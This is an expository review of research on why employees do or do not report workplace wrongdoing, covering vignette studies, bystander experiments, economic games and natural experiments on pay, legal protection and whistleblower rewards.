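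In a vignette study, people say what they would do in an invented case. *Whistleblowing Paradigms*, a review of research methods by Fischer and Gollwitzer (2023), includes an example from 1999. Ellis and Arieli asked soldiers to imagine that a higher-ranking officer had allowed others to hitchhike at forbidden times and places. The soldiers rated on a seven-point scale whether they would report it.

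A researcher needs at least four versions of a case to study severity and evidence separately. Suppose 800 people imagine working for a company that maintains lifts, where someone may have falsified an inspection record. In two versions the hidden fault could stop a lift between floors, and in the other two it could make the brakes fail. Within each pair, the participant has seen the altered record in one version and heard about it from a colleague in the other. A computer randomly assigns 200 people to each version. The results below are made up.

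| Would report | Heard about it | Saw the altered record |
|---|---|---|
| Lift could stop between floors | 30% | 50% |
| Brakes could fail | 40% | 80% |

Seeing the record raises willingness to report by 20 points for the minor fault and by 40 points for the dangerous one. The cost-benefit inequality described earlier predicts this difference. Hearsay lowers p, the chance that a report works, and danger raises B, the value of stopping the wrongdoing. Because p and B are multiplied, danger adds little when a report has almost no chance of working. With 200 readers per version, the margin of error on the extra 20 points is about 13 points either way, so the pattern is probably not due to chance.

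Random assignment spreads cautious, loyal and experienced people across the four versions of the vignette. Apart from chance, the groups differ only in what they read, so a reader can conclude that the wording caused the difference in their answers. That conclusion applies only to what people say they would do in response to these particular texts. It also doesn't extend to factors the researcher did not assign, such as age. If older participants were more willing to report, the reason might be their greater job security.

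### What predicts intentions and what predicts actions

Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, pooled 193 correlations from 26 samples totaling 18,781 people. Researchers had measured intentions to report in some samples and actual reports in others. Characteristics of the person, the setting and the wrongdoing were more strongly related to intentions than to actual reports.

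For real reports, Fischer and Gollwitzer list the factors whose correlation reached at least 0.10, enough to account for 1 percent of the variation. Employees were more likely to have reported if they were female, had tenure, liked their job, performed well, saw serious wrongdoing or worked in a climate that favoured whistleblowing. Employees who felt unsupported by their supervisor were also more likely to have reported, but the reporting may have come first, since it can lead a supervisor to withdraw support. Each correlation comes from only two to six studies.

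Some factors that predict the intention to report do not predict actual reporting in the same way. According to *Intention without action* (Oelrich, 2021), the meta-analysis found that gender and tenure were related differently to intention than to action, and it had no data on the link between age and actual reporting. The relationship between moral reasoning and reporting even seems to reverse. People who score well on tests of moral reasoning are more willing to report in hypothetical cases, but high scorers in a field experiment reported less often.

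The samples in a meta-analysis differ in many ways, so a comparison within a single survey is more informative. In the 2010 MSPB survey, federal employees who had seen wrongdoing said whether they had reported it and how likely they would be to report various wrongdoers in future. Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019), in *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*, reduced the survey's questions to 14 factors and tested them all at once; the table shows eight of them.

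| Factor | Intention to report in future | Real report in the past year |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for others | More likely | More likely |
| Understanding of watchdog agencies | More likely | More likely |
| Concern about loyalty | Less likely | Less likely |
| Fear of reprisal | Less likely | No clear link |
| Interest in awards, perks and promotion | More likely | No clear link |
| Doubts about proof or seriousness | No clear link | Less likely |
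| Importance of confidentiality and protection | No clear link | Less likely |
| Belief that the organization is fair | No clear link | More likely |

Fear of reprisal appears to affect only whether people imagine they would report, not whether they actually do, but the timing of the questions may explain this. Employees described their fears after they had reported or kept quiet. Someone who reported and suffered for it would have become more afraid, which could hide the effect of fear on those who stayed silent. The importance people attach to protection, which is closely related to fear, did predict silence.

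Oelrich surveyed 1,416 private-sector employees in China, Germany and Russia and found that fear reduced reporting more in real cases than in imagined ones. Employees who had suspected serious fraud or corruption at their company said whether they had reported it, and the others imagined such a case. Each extra point on the fear scale lowered reporting by 0.32 points in real cases and 0.08 in imagined ones. Compliance measures, such as training and a code of conduct, also had about twice the effect in real cases.

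Part of this difference comes from the scoring. Oelrich scored a real report as 5 and silence as 1, while people who imagined a case could choose anything in between, so the real scores were much more spread out. Dividing each effect by the spread of the scores cuts the ratio for fear from four to a little over two and makes the effects of compliance measures nearly equal in the two groups. Oelrich also reduced the imagined answers to yes or no in two ways, and the gap for fear was reliable in only one of them. The fear scale also includes doubt that anyone would investigate properly, which is closer to futility than to fear.

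Later reviews cover narrower subjects. *Whistleblowing in financial practice* (Al-Thani and Wright, 2026) reviews a single industry. Batolas, Perkovic and Mitkidis (2022) examined the 2005 meta-analysis's puzzling finding that people were more willing to report someone close to them. Their paper, *Psychological and Hierarchical Closeness as Opposing Factors in Whistleblowing*, pools 22 randomized experiments with 4,316 participants.

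People were less willing to report a friend than a stranger, by 0.46 standard deviations. At that size, about 68 percent of those who read about a stranger would be more willing to report than the average person who read about a friend. But people were more willing to report someone at their own level than a boss, by 0.34 standard deviations. Workplace friends tend to be at the same level, so the two effects can offset each other.

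All 22 experiments measured intentions. The effect of rank also has some support from real cases. In Ethisphere's survey, a third of the witnesses who stayed silent said they did so partly because the wrongdoer was senior. The estimate for friendship is based only on stated intentions.

### Severity

Severity is among the better-supported predictors of reporting because it is related to both intentions and actual reports. The link with actual reports appears in the 2005 meta-analysis. Dungan and colleagues could also better predict which federal employees had reported wrongdoing when they added its frequency and cost to their analysis.

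Survey respondents judge severity themselves, usually after deciding whether to report. They have good reason to remember the wrongdoing as serious if they risked their careers to report it, and as trivial if they ignored it. A vignette avoids this problem because the researcher sets the severity, but the reader risks nothing. In a real case, serious wrongdoing may involve powerful people who can retaliate, so severity can make reporting riskier as well as more valuable. The effect of severity on reporting could therefore be larger in vignettes than in real cases.

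### Strength of evidence and ambiguity

The doubts in the federal data were about whether the evidence was sufficient, whether the matter was serious enough and whether it counted as wrongdoing. Dungan and colleagues averaged the three, so their result can't show which one mattered. In their analysis, 57 percent of witnesses had reported the wrongdoing to someone with authority. Each extra point of doubt on a four-point scale cut the odds of having reported by 17 percent, which would lower a 57 percent chance to 53 percent.

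Doubt did not predict intentions to report, perhaps because people who imagine wrongdoing tend to imagine being sure of it. Vignettes encourage this by presenting the wrongdoing as fact. But the survey asked about doubts in a future case, and employees who had kept quiet may have emphasized those doubts to justify their silence.

Surveys such as Gallup's and MSPB's exclude hearsay, so they provide little evidence about it. Whether evidence is hearsay should matter, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that an inspection record is false. Hearing a rumour that is three times as likely to circulate if the record is false as if it is true raises the chance to about 14 percent. Seeing an original reading that doesn't match the record, which is fifty times as likely if the record is false, raises it to about 72 percent. An engineer who reports the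 rumour will probably be accusing an innocent colleague, and may reasonably prefer to check first.

A document helps most when it shows the wrongdoing by itself, as an altered inspection record does. Fifty genuine invoices, by contrast, may point to theft only through the pattern of their dates and amounts.

Surveys and vignettes can both overstate how often people report conduct when the facts are clear but people disagree about whether it is wrong. Surveys miss people who did not think they had seen wrongdoing, like the General Motors engineers. Vignettes often indicate in the text that the conduct is wrong, as the hitchhiking case did by calling the times and places forbidden.

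Someone who warns of future harm has to convince others that it is likely, without an injury or missing money to point to. The unspoken rule that employees should have solid data before speaking up suggests many would wait. The federal results can't show how many, because few of the cases involved a danger to public health or safety. A vignette study could describe the same defect before and after an accident, but participants would know the defect was real in both versions.

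### Fairness against loyalty

Cost-benefit theories don't explain why two people with equal proof and equal fear might act differently. In *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013) proposed that the decision involves a conflict between fairness and loyalty. Fairness means treating everyone equally, including people outside the group, while loyalty means putting one's own group first. An employee who says nothing about a colleague's fraud may therefore be acting on a moral value, loyalty.

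Dungan, Waytz and Young (2015) describe in a short review a first study in which people who valued fairness over loyalty were more willing to report wrongdoing. The researchers later encouraged some workers on an online marketplace to think about fairness and others to think about loyalty. The fairness group was more willing to report another worker's careless work. These workers faced a real decision, but Fischer and Gollwitzer consider the offence too mild to count as wrongdoing and think the study measured something closer to punishment.

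The federal data cover real and often costly wrongdoing. Dungan and colleagues found that, of 14 factors, concern for others had the largest effect on whether witnesses had reported it. One extra point of this concern on a five-point scale would raise a 57 percent chance of reporting to 64 percent, while one extra point of concern about loyalty on a four-point scale would lower it from 57 to 54 percent. The effect of loyalty became too weak to be reliable once the researchers accounted for the frequency and cost of the wrongdoing.

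The loyalty scale also probably measures more than loyalty. It includes worry about damaging relationships with colleagues and about being seen as disloyal, which could equally be fear of social punishment. Milliken and colleagues classified a similar worry as fear in their interviews about silence. People who had reported wrongdoing may also have described themselves as more caring afterwards.

To deal with this last problem, Dungan and colleagues asked 150 US workers about all 14 factors before mentioning whistleblowing. Only concern for others and loyalty reliably predicted willingness to report. Yet when the workers rated how important each factor would be, they ranked concern for others ninth and loyalty eleventh, well behind protection from reprisal. The study again measured intentions, and a sample of 150 could easily be too small to detect a modest effect of fear.

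Loyalty can also encourage reporting. In another experiment that Dungan and colleagues cite, reminding people of their loyalty to a group made them more willing to report wrongdoing within it. Van Houwelingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that employees also choose between different loyalties, for example to a team or to a whole profession. They found that how abstractly people think about a case affects whether they report it. Their early evidence suggests that this happens because the level of abstraction changes which group's interests people identify with.

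### Nine in ten would report, but about half did

About nine in ten employees told Gallup that they would report unethical behaviour, but only 43 percent of those who knew of any had reported it. Ethisphere's figures were 93 and 50 percent. The higher figure in each pair covers all employees and the lower one only witnesses, so the gaps of more than 40 points do not mean that 40 percent of employees failed to do what they said they would.

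Of every 1,000 employees in Ethisphere's survey, about 70 did not say they would report misconduct. About 50 had seen misconduct, and 25 of those had kept quiet. All 25 could have been among the 70, in which case nobody's actions contradicted their answer. In Gallup's survey, about 100 of every 1,000 did not say they would report, while about 131 knew of unethical behaviour and kept quiet. At least 31 people therefore said they would report but had not done so. They are 13 percent of the 230 who knew of unethical behaviour, so at least 13 points of the 47-point gap cannot be explained by who the witnesses were.

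These are extreme cases, and it would be odd if nearly all the unwilling employees happened to be witnesses. But some overlap is likely, because wrongdoing is probably more common where managers ignore reports, and employees there have less reason to report it.

Imagined and real events also differ. Someone who imagines misconduct probably thinks of a clear, serious case in which nobody else has acted, while real witnesses include people who saw something minor or knew that a colleague had already reported the misconduct.

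Oelrich reduced this problem by asking both groups about significant economic crime. The average scores imply that about 42 percent of those with a real suspicion had reported it. The average for imagined cases was 3.35 on the five-point scale, equivalent to 59 percent if "undecided" counts as half a yes, a gap of about 16 points. Roughly a third of those who imagined a case were undecided, and many of them might have said yes if forced to choose. This gap may partly reflect differences in evidence, because the real cases began with a suspicion, whereas respondents to the imagined ones were asked to picture having observed the crime.

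What people say they would do can differ greatly from what people do, even when the event is the same. Fischer and Gollwitzer cite research by Bocchiaro and colleagues in which 65 percent of people who read about a situation said they would report it, but only 9 percent of those who faced it in a laboratory did. People who say they would report wrongdoing in a vignette risk nothing and make a good impression. The best test would record employees' intentions before they encounter wrongdoing and then follow them, but in 2023 Fischer and Gollwitzer knew of no study that had measured employees before anyone knew who would blow the whistle.

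## Experiments on what people do when others also know

In an experiment published in 2012 by the psychologists Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange, far fewer people reported wrongdoing than others had predicted. As Fischer and Gollwitzer describe it, an experimenter told each of 149 students about a study of sensory deprivation that had supposedly caused panic and hallucinations in an earlier trial. The experimenter then asked the student to write to fellow students describing the study as "exciting" and "incredible", without mentioning the ill effects. Students who objected could report the study to the university's ethics committee by putting a completed form in a mailbox in the laboratory.

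| Response | Students who faced the request (149) | People who predicted their own response (138) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the message | 77% | 4% |
| Refused | 14% | 32% |
| Reported it to the committee | 9% | 65% |

The 9 percent who reported were only 14 people, so the true rate could be about 6 to 15 percent, but even 15 percent is far below the prediction. Nobody stood to lose a job, and reporting took a minute or two, so large numbers of people can stay silent even when they don't fear dismissal. The researchers found no personality traits that separated the students who reported from those who refused or obeyed.

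A direct question may make reporting easier. In a 1991 study by Miceli, Dozier and Near, an experimenter asked students to fake answers that fitted a hypothesis. The students were later asked on a questionnaire whether anyone had requested something objectionable, and 31.5 percent of the 295 students described the faking. The two experiments differ in other ways, so the question is only one possible reason for the higher rate.

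### A seizure over the intercom

Bocchiaro's students each decided alone, whereas an employee often knows that colleagues have seen the same thing. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, tested whether people are slower to act when they believe that others also know. They were responding to the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York, which 38 neighbours had reportedly watched without calling the police. They suspected that diffusion of responsibility was the cause, meaning that each witness feels less responsible when others share the duty to act and the blame for not acting, and can also suppose that somebody else has already called for help.

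In their experiment, each psychology student sat alone in a room and talked over an intercom about the problems of college life. All the other voices were recordings. One voice mentioned being prone to seizures and later began to stammer, choke and beg for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student couldn't find out what anyone else was doing. An assistant waited down the corridor, and the researchers timed how long each student took to leave the room.

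| Others who could supposedly hear the seizure | Students | Reported it before the voice was cut off | Average time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

The groups were small, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. Every student who believed no one else could hear the seizure eventually reported it, compared with 62 percent of those who believed four others could hear it. Students who had not left the room within three minutes never did, although the researchers waited for six.

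The students who did not help were still concerned. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought that these students had never decided against helping and were still torn when the experiment ended. An employee who keeps meaning to report something may be similarly torn.

Students in the larger groups knew that others were listening but said this had not affected what they did. The results showed that it had, so the silent witnesses in the LRN survey may also have underestimated how much their colleagues affected them.

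### Calm colleagues and disapproving colleagues

Other people can also discourage a witness by appearing unconcerned. If five engineers see an odd test result and four carry on working, the fifth may take their calm as evidence that the result is fine. The other four may be just as worried, and misled in the same way. EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology* lists the steps that Latané and Darley thought a witness must go through before helping, including noticing the event, interpreting it as an emergency and accepting responsibility. Calm colleagues affect how a witness interprets the event, while diffusion of responsibility affects a witness who already knows that something is wrong.

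The intercom experiment isolates diffusion of responsibility fairly well because the students could not see or hear how anyone else reacted. They worried about looking foolish if they overreacted, but they all had to approach the same assistant, however large they thought their group was. Fear of being judged therefore doesn't easily explain why students in supposedly larger groups were slower to seek help. That fear could matter much more in an office, where an engineer may be certain that a result is false and feel responsible for reporting it, but still dread what the team will say.

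A company that wants to hear about such results has to know whether engineers stay silent because each expects someone else to report or because each takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. Making one engineer responsible for raising anomalies would reduce diffusion of responsibility, but it won't help if that engineer has been wrongly reassured by everyone's calm. Encouraging the engineers to compare notes might correct the mistake, but each of them would also learn that four other people could make the report.

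Colleagues can also make it easier to act. In *On the dynamics of disobedience*, Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2017) put a similar request to students in Palermo, with 100 people in each version of the experiment. Only 21 percent of those who faced the experimenter alone refused, although 86 percent of those who read about the situation predicted that they would. When two actors posing as students objected aloud and declined to write the message, 76 percent of the real students refused too. When the experimenter just mentioned that some students had refused, 26 percent did, which is not reliably different from the 21 percent who refused when alone.

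The actors' objections made it clearer that the request was wrong. Anyone who wrote the message also had to do so beside two people who had just called it unethical. One student admitted that they would have written the message if the actors had not objected. So once somebody has objected openly, the wish to avoid disapproval can encourage others to speak up. News that an absent person has objected seems to help much less, perhaps because it is less vivid and nobody is there to disapprove. However, the experiment measured refusal, and a person who refuses to take part in wrongdoing may still never report it.

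### Open secrets at work

Hussain, Shu and colleagues (2019), in *The voice bystander effect*, looked for diffusion of responsibility in employees' decisions to take problems to management. They ran three studies, whose sample sizes come from Maryland Smith Research's *The Science of Open Secrets at Work* (2019):

- Among 132 employees of a large electronics company, surveyed along with their managers, people were less willing to speak up about problems they thought their colleagues also knew about.
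- In a laboratory experiment, 163 undergraduates working in a mock hierarchy were less willing to raise an issue when others shared the information.
- In a vignette study, 440 working adults in the United States gave the same pattern of answers.

The pattern held when the researchers controlled for whether people felt safe speaking up and whether they thought it would make a difference. This suggests that shared knowledge lowers D, the sense of duty in the cost-benefit inequality, in addition to any effect it has on the expected benefits and risks.

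The survey alone would be weak evidence, because employees may have already raised a widely known problem without result, or may assume the boss can see it. The two experiments largely avoid this difficulty because the researchers controlled who knew what. But one used students and the other measured intentions, and all three studies concerned workplace problems in general rather than crimes.

Some of this silence is sensible, because a second report adds little if a colleague is about to tell the manager, and hearing the same complaint from twelve people wastes time. Silence becomes dangerous when all twelve rely on one another to report. Hussain and colleagues found this most likely where an employee's colleagues were on good terms with managers, because the employee could then reasonably expect one of them to pass the problem on. A manager who gets on well with the whole team may therefore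 be slow to hear about a problem they all know about.

### When bystanders do step in

In *The Bystander-Effect*, Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011) pooled 105 results from bystander experiments with more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, about 64 percent of people who are alone would be more willing to help than the average person with others present.

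The effect was weaker when the situation looked dangerous, when the perpetrator was present, and when helping carried a physical risk. It was also weaker when the bystanders were not strangers, or were real participants rather than actors told to stay passive. Fischer and colleagues explain the results for danger by arguing that people recognize a dangerous emergency faster and find it more upsetting, which pushes them to help.

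An earlier experiment by Fischer and others shows how large the difference can be. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, participants witnessed a man becoming violent toward a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50 percent of participants who were alone went to help, but only 6 percent of those sitting with another person did. When he was large and brutish, 44 percent of those alone and 40 percent of those with another person helped. The 86 participants were spread over four versions of the experiment, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the contrast fits the pooled results.

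It's hard to say whether organizational wrongdoing is more like the situation with the small man or the one with the large man. Coworkers know each other, which should weaken the bystander effect, but Hussain and colleagues still found it among coworkers. A falsified inspection record doesn't look like an emergency, even when it could kill people. The perpetrator may be in another building, and the risks of reporting are to one's career and friendships rather than one's physical safety. On balance, most fraud probably resembles the less obviously dangerous situations, in which other witnesses make the most difference.

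In street conflicts, by contrast, people were more likely to intervene when more bystanders were present. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and the English city of Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. At least one bystander tried to calm things down or help a victim in 91 percent of them. Each extra bystander raised the odds that someone would step in by about 10 percent. For example, ten more bystanders would raise an 80 percent chance of help to about 91 percent.

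This is much higher than most earlier estimates. Studies based on police files had found that bystanders intervened in 11 percent and 74 percent of incidents, while observers in bars had found 26 to 40 percent. Philpot and colleagues argue that cameras record actions that are left out of notes and files. Counting a calming gesture as intervention raises their figure, but the recordings had no sound, so the researchers missed anyone who intervened only by speaking. They counted everyone except the two people in the original conflict as a bystander, including any friends who had come with them.

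Philpot and colleagues also point out that later research has questioned the story of 38 passive witnesses to the Genovese murder. But they did not test whether a given person would have been more likely to help if alone, so their footage does not refute Darley and Latané's experiment.

### The chance for each witness and the chance for the group

On average, 16 bystanders were present at each street conflict and just under 4 intervened. About 77 percent of bystanders did nothing, though someone helped in nine out of ten conflicts. Liebst, Philpot and colleagues (2020) similarly counted 417 people who intervened and 636 who did not in 93 recordings of public disputes. A researcher who interviewed a random bystander afterwards would therefore usually reach someone who had not intervened.

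Darley and Latané calculated that a victim would be about equally likely to get help whether one, two or five people were listening, because the extra listeners made up for each person's lower chance of reporting. A student who believed nobody else could hear had an 85 percent chance of reporting the seizure before the voice was cut off. With two listeners, each had a 62 percent chance, so the chance that at least one reported was 1 − 0.38², or 86 percent. With five listeners, each had a 31 percent chance, so the chance that at least one reported was 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84 percent.

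People in the larger group were slower to respond, however. After 45 seconds, about half of the single listeners had reported the seizure, but none of those who believed that four others could hear it had done so.

When each person is unlikely to act, extra witnesses make a report more likely unless they strongly discourage one another. Suppose seven employees each have a 9.4 percent chance of reporting a fraud, the rate among Bocchiaro's students. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one report is about 50 percent. If knowing about the other six halves each person's chance to 4.7 percent, the chance of at least one report falls to about 29 percent, still three times that of a single witness. The group would be less likely than a single witness to produce a report only if each person's chance fell below about 1.4 percent, roughly a seventh of its original level.

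Diffusion of responsibility alone is therefore unlikely to explain why a whole department keeps a secret. A better explanation is that colleagues influence one another or fear the same supervisor, so their decisions are not independent. The students in the separate rooms could not influence one another, so multiplying each student's chance of not acting gives a fair estimate of the chance that none would act.

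### Games with money at stake

Economists study reporting with games in which participants win or lose real money. In a game by Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), two employees and a manager form a firm. The employees earn money for themselves and the firm by adding numbers. The manager can earn more for the firm by solving harder sums or by "breaking the law", which takes money from participants who play the public. Before learning what the manager did, the employees say whether they would report a violation. Reporting costs both the employee and the manager money and returns none to the public.

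Fischer and Gollwitzer found that 33 percent of 471 participants chose to report. An employee who cared only about money would never report, so many people will pay something to see a wrongdoer punished. The 33 percent is an average across several versions of the game, and the rates differed considerably between them.

A game lets researchers change one payment at a time. Suppose reporting costs $2 and 30 percent of employees report. The researchers could then remove the cost, as a perfect law against retaliation would, or add a $5 reward. They could also let the other players fine anyone who reports. If they assign people to these versions at random, any reliable difference from 30 percent is due to the change. A reward might attract people who care little about the public but put off a few who don't want to look as if they reported for money. The game would measure the net effect.

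Bartuli, Djawadi and Fahr (2016) used a simpler firm with one manager and one employee, who split its earnings 60 to 40. The manager receives money meant for a charity and can divert it to the firm, which also increases the employee's earnings. The employee finds out and can report the manager, at a cost to both. They play several rounds, so an employee who keeps quiet once can still report later. Of 88 participants who saw the manager divert the money, 37.5 percent reported it.

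That employee is the only one who can report, whereas in the game by Butler and colleagues another employee could also report. The rates are similar, but this is weak evidence about diffusion of responsibility because the games also differ in their payments, rounds and victims. A proper test would use the same game with one, two and five employees.

In both games a report always works, because the manager loses money as soon as the employee reports. That removes the sense of futility that keeps many employees quiet. The rules also make the wrongdoing obvious, so no player is in the position of the General Motors engineers who didn't realize their ignition switch was dangerous.

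Fischer and Gollwitzer think games model the financial cost of reporting well but may be worse at modelling emotional consequences, such as being shunned by colleagues. A player who reports the manager loses only a few dollars, while an accountant who does the same may have to share an office with the manager's friends for years, or ask the manager for a reference. Real rewards can also be much larger, since a successful qui tam suit can pay tens of millions of dollars after years of waiting.

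The games also ask every employee to decide whether to report. At work, nobody normally asks, so an employee can put off the decision every day without ever choosing silence. And because a game lasts about an hour, it can't show how people respond when the wrongdoing is still going on a year later. By then a witness has good reason to think either that no colleague has reported it, which makes the witness's own report more valuable, or that someone has and management ignored them, which makes another report look pointless.

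## Natural experiments with pay, legal protection and secrecy agreements

In a laboratory game, researchers can change the cost of reporting a manager by only a few dollars. Courts and legislatures sometimes change the stakes for real employees by far more. When a change affects only some employees, researchers can compare them with the others before and after it.

Suppose one state raises its unemployment benefits, and safety complaints there rise over the next year from 20 to 27 per 100,000 workers. In neighbouring states, which left their benefits unchanged, complaints rise from 18 to 22. That increase of 4 must have some other cause, perhaps a well-publicized accident, which probably had a similar effect in the first state. Subtracting it from the first state's increase of 7 leaves 3 extra complaints per 100,000 workers as the estimated effect of the higher benefits. Economists call this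 method difference-in-differences.

The estimate is right only if complaints would have risen equally in both places without the new benefits. Nobody can observe that, but it is easier to believe if complaints in the two places had risen and fallen together for years beforehand. Even then, the estimate would be wrong if the first state had also launched a campaign to encourage complaints in the same month.

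### Shares and options

Many companies pay their staff partly in shares or in options, which are rights to buy shares later at a price fixed in advance. Both usually vest over several years, so employees earn them gradually and lose the unvested part if they leave.

An engineer might hold 4,000 unvested shares, worth $200,000 at $50 a share, with 1,000 vesting each year. Suppose the engineer discovers that the company has falsified a safety test. If reporting it makes the share price fall by 20 percent, the average fall when the frauds in Dyck and colleagues' records came to light, the shares lose $40,000 in value. If the company dismisses the engineer, the engineer loses all $200,000. With a 20 percent chance of dismissal, the expected loss from reporting is 0.2 × $200,000 + 0.8 × $40,000, or $72,000. The engineer may also be tempted to wait. If the next 1,000 shares vest in three months,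 keeping quiet until then is worth about $50,000, but the engineer will face the same temptation a year later.

Options can make the loss steeper. An option to buy at $45 brings a profit of $5 when the share price is $50 and nothing when it falls to $40, so a 20 percent fall wipes out the profit.

*Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examined whether companies that misreport their finances give ordinary staff more stock options, and whether those staff then become less likely to blow the whistle. It used 784 shareholder lawsuits against 663 companies from 1996 to 2011. Posner (2016) reports the main figures.

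| Companies and period | Options granted to ordinary staff, as a share of all the company's shares |
|---|---|
| Accused companies, before the misreporting | 2.17% |
| Accused companies, during the misreporting | 2.49% |
| Accused companies, after it became public | 1.67% |
| Companies in the control group | 1.62% |
| During the misreporting, where an employee blew the whistle | 1.37% |
| During the misreporting, where no employee did | 2.44% |

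Companies without a whistleblower had granted 78 percent more options than companies with one. Their employees also held more options in total, equal to 6.14 percent of all shares, compared with 3.47 percent at companies with a whistleblower. These last two figures can't average out to 2.49 percent, so they presumably come from a slightly different sample.

This is the weakest design among the studies of incentives, because the companies chose the pay themselves instead of having a court or legislature change it. About two-thirds of the gap between the accused companies and the control group already existed before the misreporting began (0.55 of 0.87 percentage points). The control group was every other company in a database on executive pay, according to Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few* (2016), so the two groups could differ in many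 ways. For example, a fast-growing company may pay in options to save cash and also be under more pressure to exaggerate its profits.

The link between option grants and whistleblowing has a similar problem. The study counted qui tam suits as whistleblowing, and these require a fraud against the government. If hospital companies, which often bill the government, grant fewer options than software companies, whistleblowing would be more common where grants are low even if no employee thought about the share price. Call and colleagues describe their own evidence as "circumstantial". A published critique, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, makes the same assessment and describes some of the evidence as puzzling.

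Consistent with this, Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management*, found that when companies gave ordinary staff more options, they also did more to make their earnings look better. They did this mainly through business decisions, such as postponing maintenance to reach a profit target, rather than through bookkeeping. Neither a shortage of cash nor an overvalued share price explained the pattern, which was weaker where outsiders monitored the company closely. Much of this behaviour is legal, however, so the finding is weak evidence about who would report a crime.

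Owning shares could also encourage people to report. A draft paper, *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions*, sets out the argument that long-term shareholders want someone to stop a fraud before it grows. The effect probably depends on when employees can sell. An employee who can sell next week gains if the fraud stays hidden until then, but one who must hold the shares for five years may well still own them when it comes out.

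### Unemployment benefits and the cost of dismissal

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in US unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly. After an increase, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so at least some of the extra complaints were valid. The effects were concentrated in companies with poor employee relations and weak internal controls, where retaliation is more likely. This pattern suggests that higher benefits did not simply make employees at all companies more willing to complain.

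In the cost-benefit inequality, better benefits lower R, the harm that retaliation does. It is more striking that they had any effect because they help only with the first months without pay and don't stop a manager from dismissing anyone. They also don't repair a ruined reputation or make colleagues less hostile.

The main weakness is that governments do not raise benefits at random. A legislature that raises them may also support workers in other ways, such as publicizing their right to complain. Safety complaints are also a special case, because a machine operator who reports a missing guard is protecting their own hands. An accountant who reports inflated revenue gets no such protection and may respond less to higher benefits.

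Research on sexual harassment supports the idea that people report less when losing a job would hurt more. According to Equitable Growth, Dahl and Knepper found that underreporting of harassment increases as the job market gets worse. They also found that women in male-dominated workplaces become more reluctant to report, even though harassment is more common there. When jobs are scarce, dismissal does more harm and leaving is harder, so we can't tell from this finding how much of the underreporting comes from fear of retaliation and how much from having fewer other jobs to go to.

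### Rewards for reporting fraud

In Dyck and colleagues' records, employees exposed a larger share of frauds in health care, where qui tam suits are common, but health-care fraud may also be easier to notice. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, avoided this problem by using three appeals-court rulings that raised the likely reward in some parts of the United States but not in others. A 1994 ruling weakened the government's power to influence settlements in suits it had not joined. In 2002 another court decided that damages could exceed the amount in the original complaint, and in 2007 a third allowed penalties far larger than the damages. Appeals courts assign judges to such cases at random, so the rulings had little to do with how much fraud there was locally.

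The researchers analysed 5,138 qui tam suits from 1994 to 2012. District courts covered by the rulings received 6.9 percent more suits. The number of suits did not fall elsewhere, which suggests that whistleblowers were not just moving their suits to the more generous courts, even though they may file wherever the accused company does business. Whistleblowers were also no less likely to have raised the matter inside the company before suing, contrary to what critics of rewards had predicted.

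After the rulings, the Justice Department spent 36.5 percent longer investigating the average suit, and the share of suits it joined and the share that settled each rose by about 3 percent. These results are good evidence that the suits did not get worse, contrary to critics' prediction of a flood of baseless ones. Dey and colleagues conclude that the information had become more valuable. They may be right, but the evidence for this is weaker, because the rulings could have produced the same pattern without any better information. A company that faces larger penalties has more reason to settle, and the 1994 ruling gave the Department a reason to join more suits, because it could no longer block a bad settlement in a suit it had not joined.

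The rulings only added to an existing reward, which may explain why the increase was 6.9 percent despite such large sums. Introducing a reward where there was none could have a much larger effect. The study can't show how many employees stayed silent, because it includes only people who sued.

In the court filings that Dey and colleagues studied, more than a third of these whistleblowers said that the company had fired them, and about 16 percent said it had harassed them. They reported no retaliation in 21 percent of cases, which is close to what Dyck and colleagues found among famous whistleblowers. They also said that companies had mostly ignored the original complaint, opening an internal investigation in 6 percent of cases. These claims were made during a lawsuit, by people with some reason to describe the company harshly.

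Whistleblowers' later careers look better than those accounts suggest. Among 89 whistleblowers with profiles on a professional networking site, finding a new job took about a year on average. The next job was better or equivalent for 52 percent and worse for 10 percent, while 21 percent became self-employed. After about eight years, 58 percent had a job at least as good as the one they had lost. But people who never worked again are less likely to keep up a professional profile, so these figures probably overstate how well whistleblowers fare.

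To estimate lost income, the researchers compared whistleblowers with colleagues of the same sex, a similar age and a similar position at the same company. One, five and ten years after the suit, the whistleblowers' income was 7.3 to 8.6 percent lower, or about $5,500 to $6,500 a year. But the researchers measured income by the median income in each person's neighbourhood, so a whistleblower who lost half their salary but stayed in the same house would appear to have lost nothing. They found no meaningful difference in divorces or traffic violations.

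The expected reward was about $140,000, enough to cover more than 20 years of losses at $6,500 a year. That average is misleading for anyone deciding whether to sue, because fewer than 30 percent of the suits settled. If 30 percent of whistleblowers received a reward and the average includes those who got nothing, the winners received about $467,000 each and the other 70 percent were not compensated for their losses.

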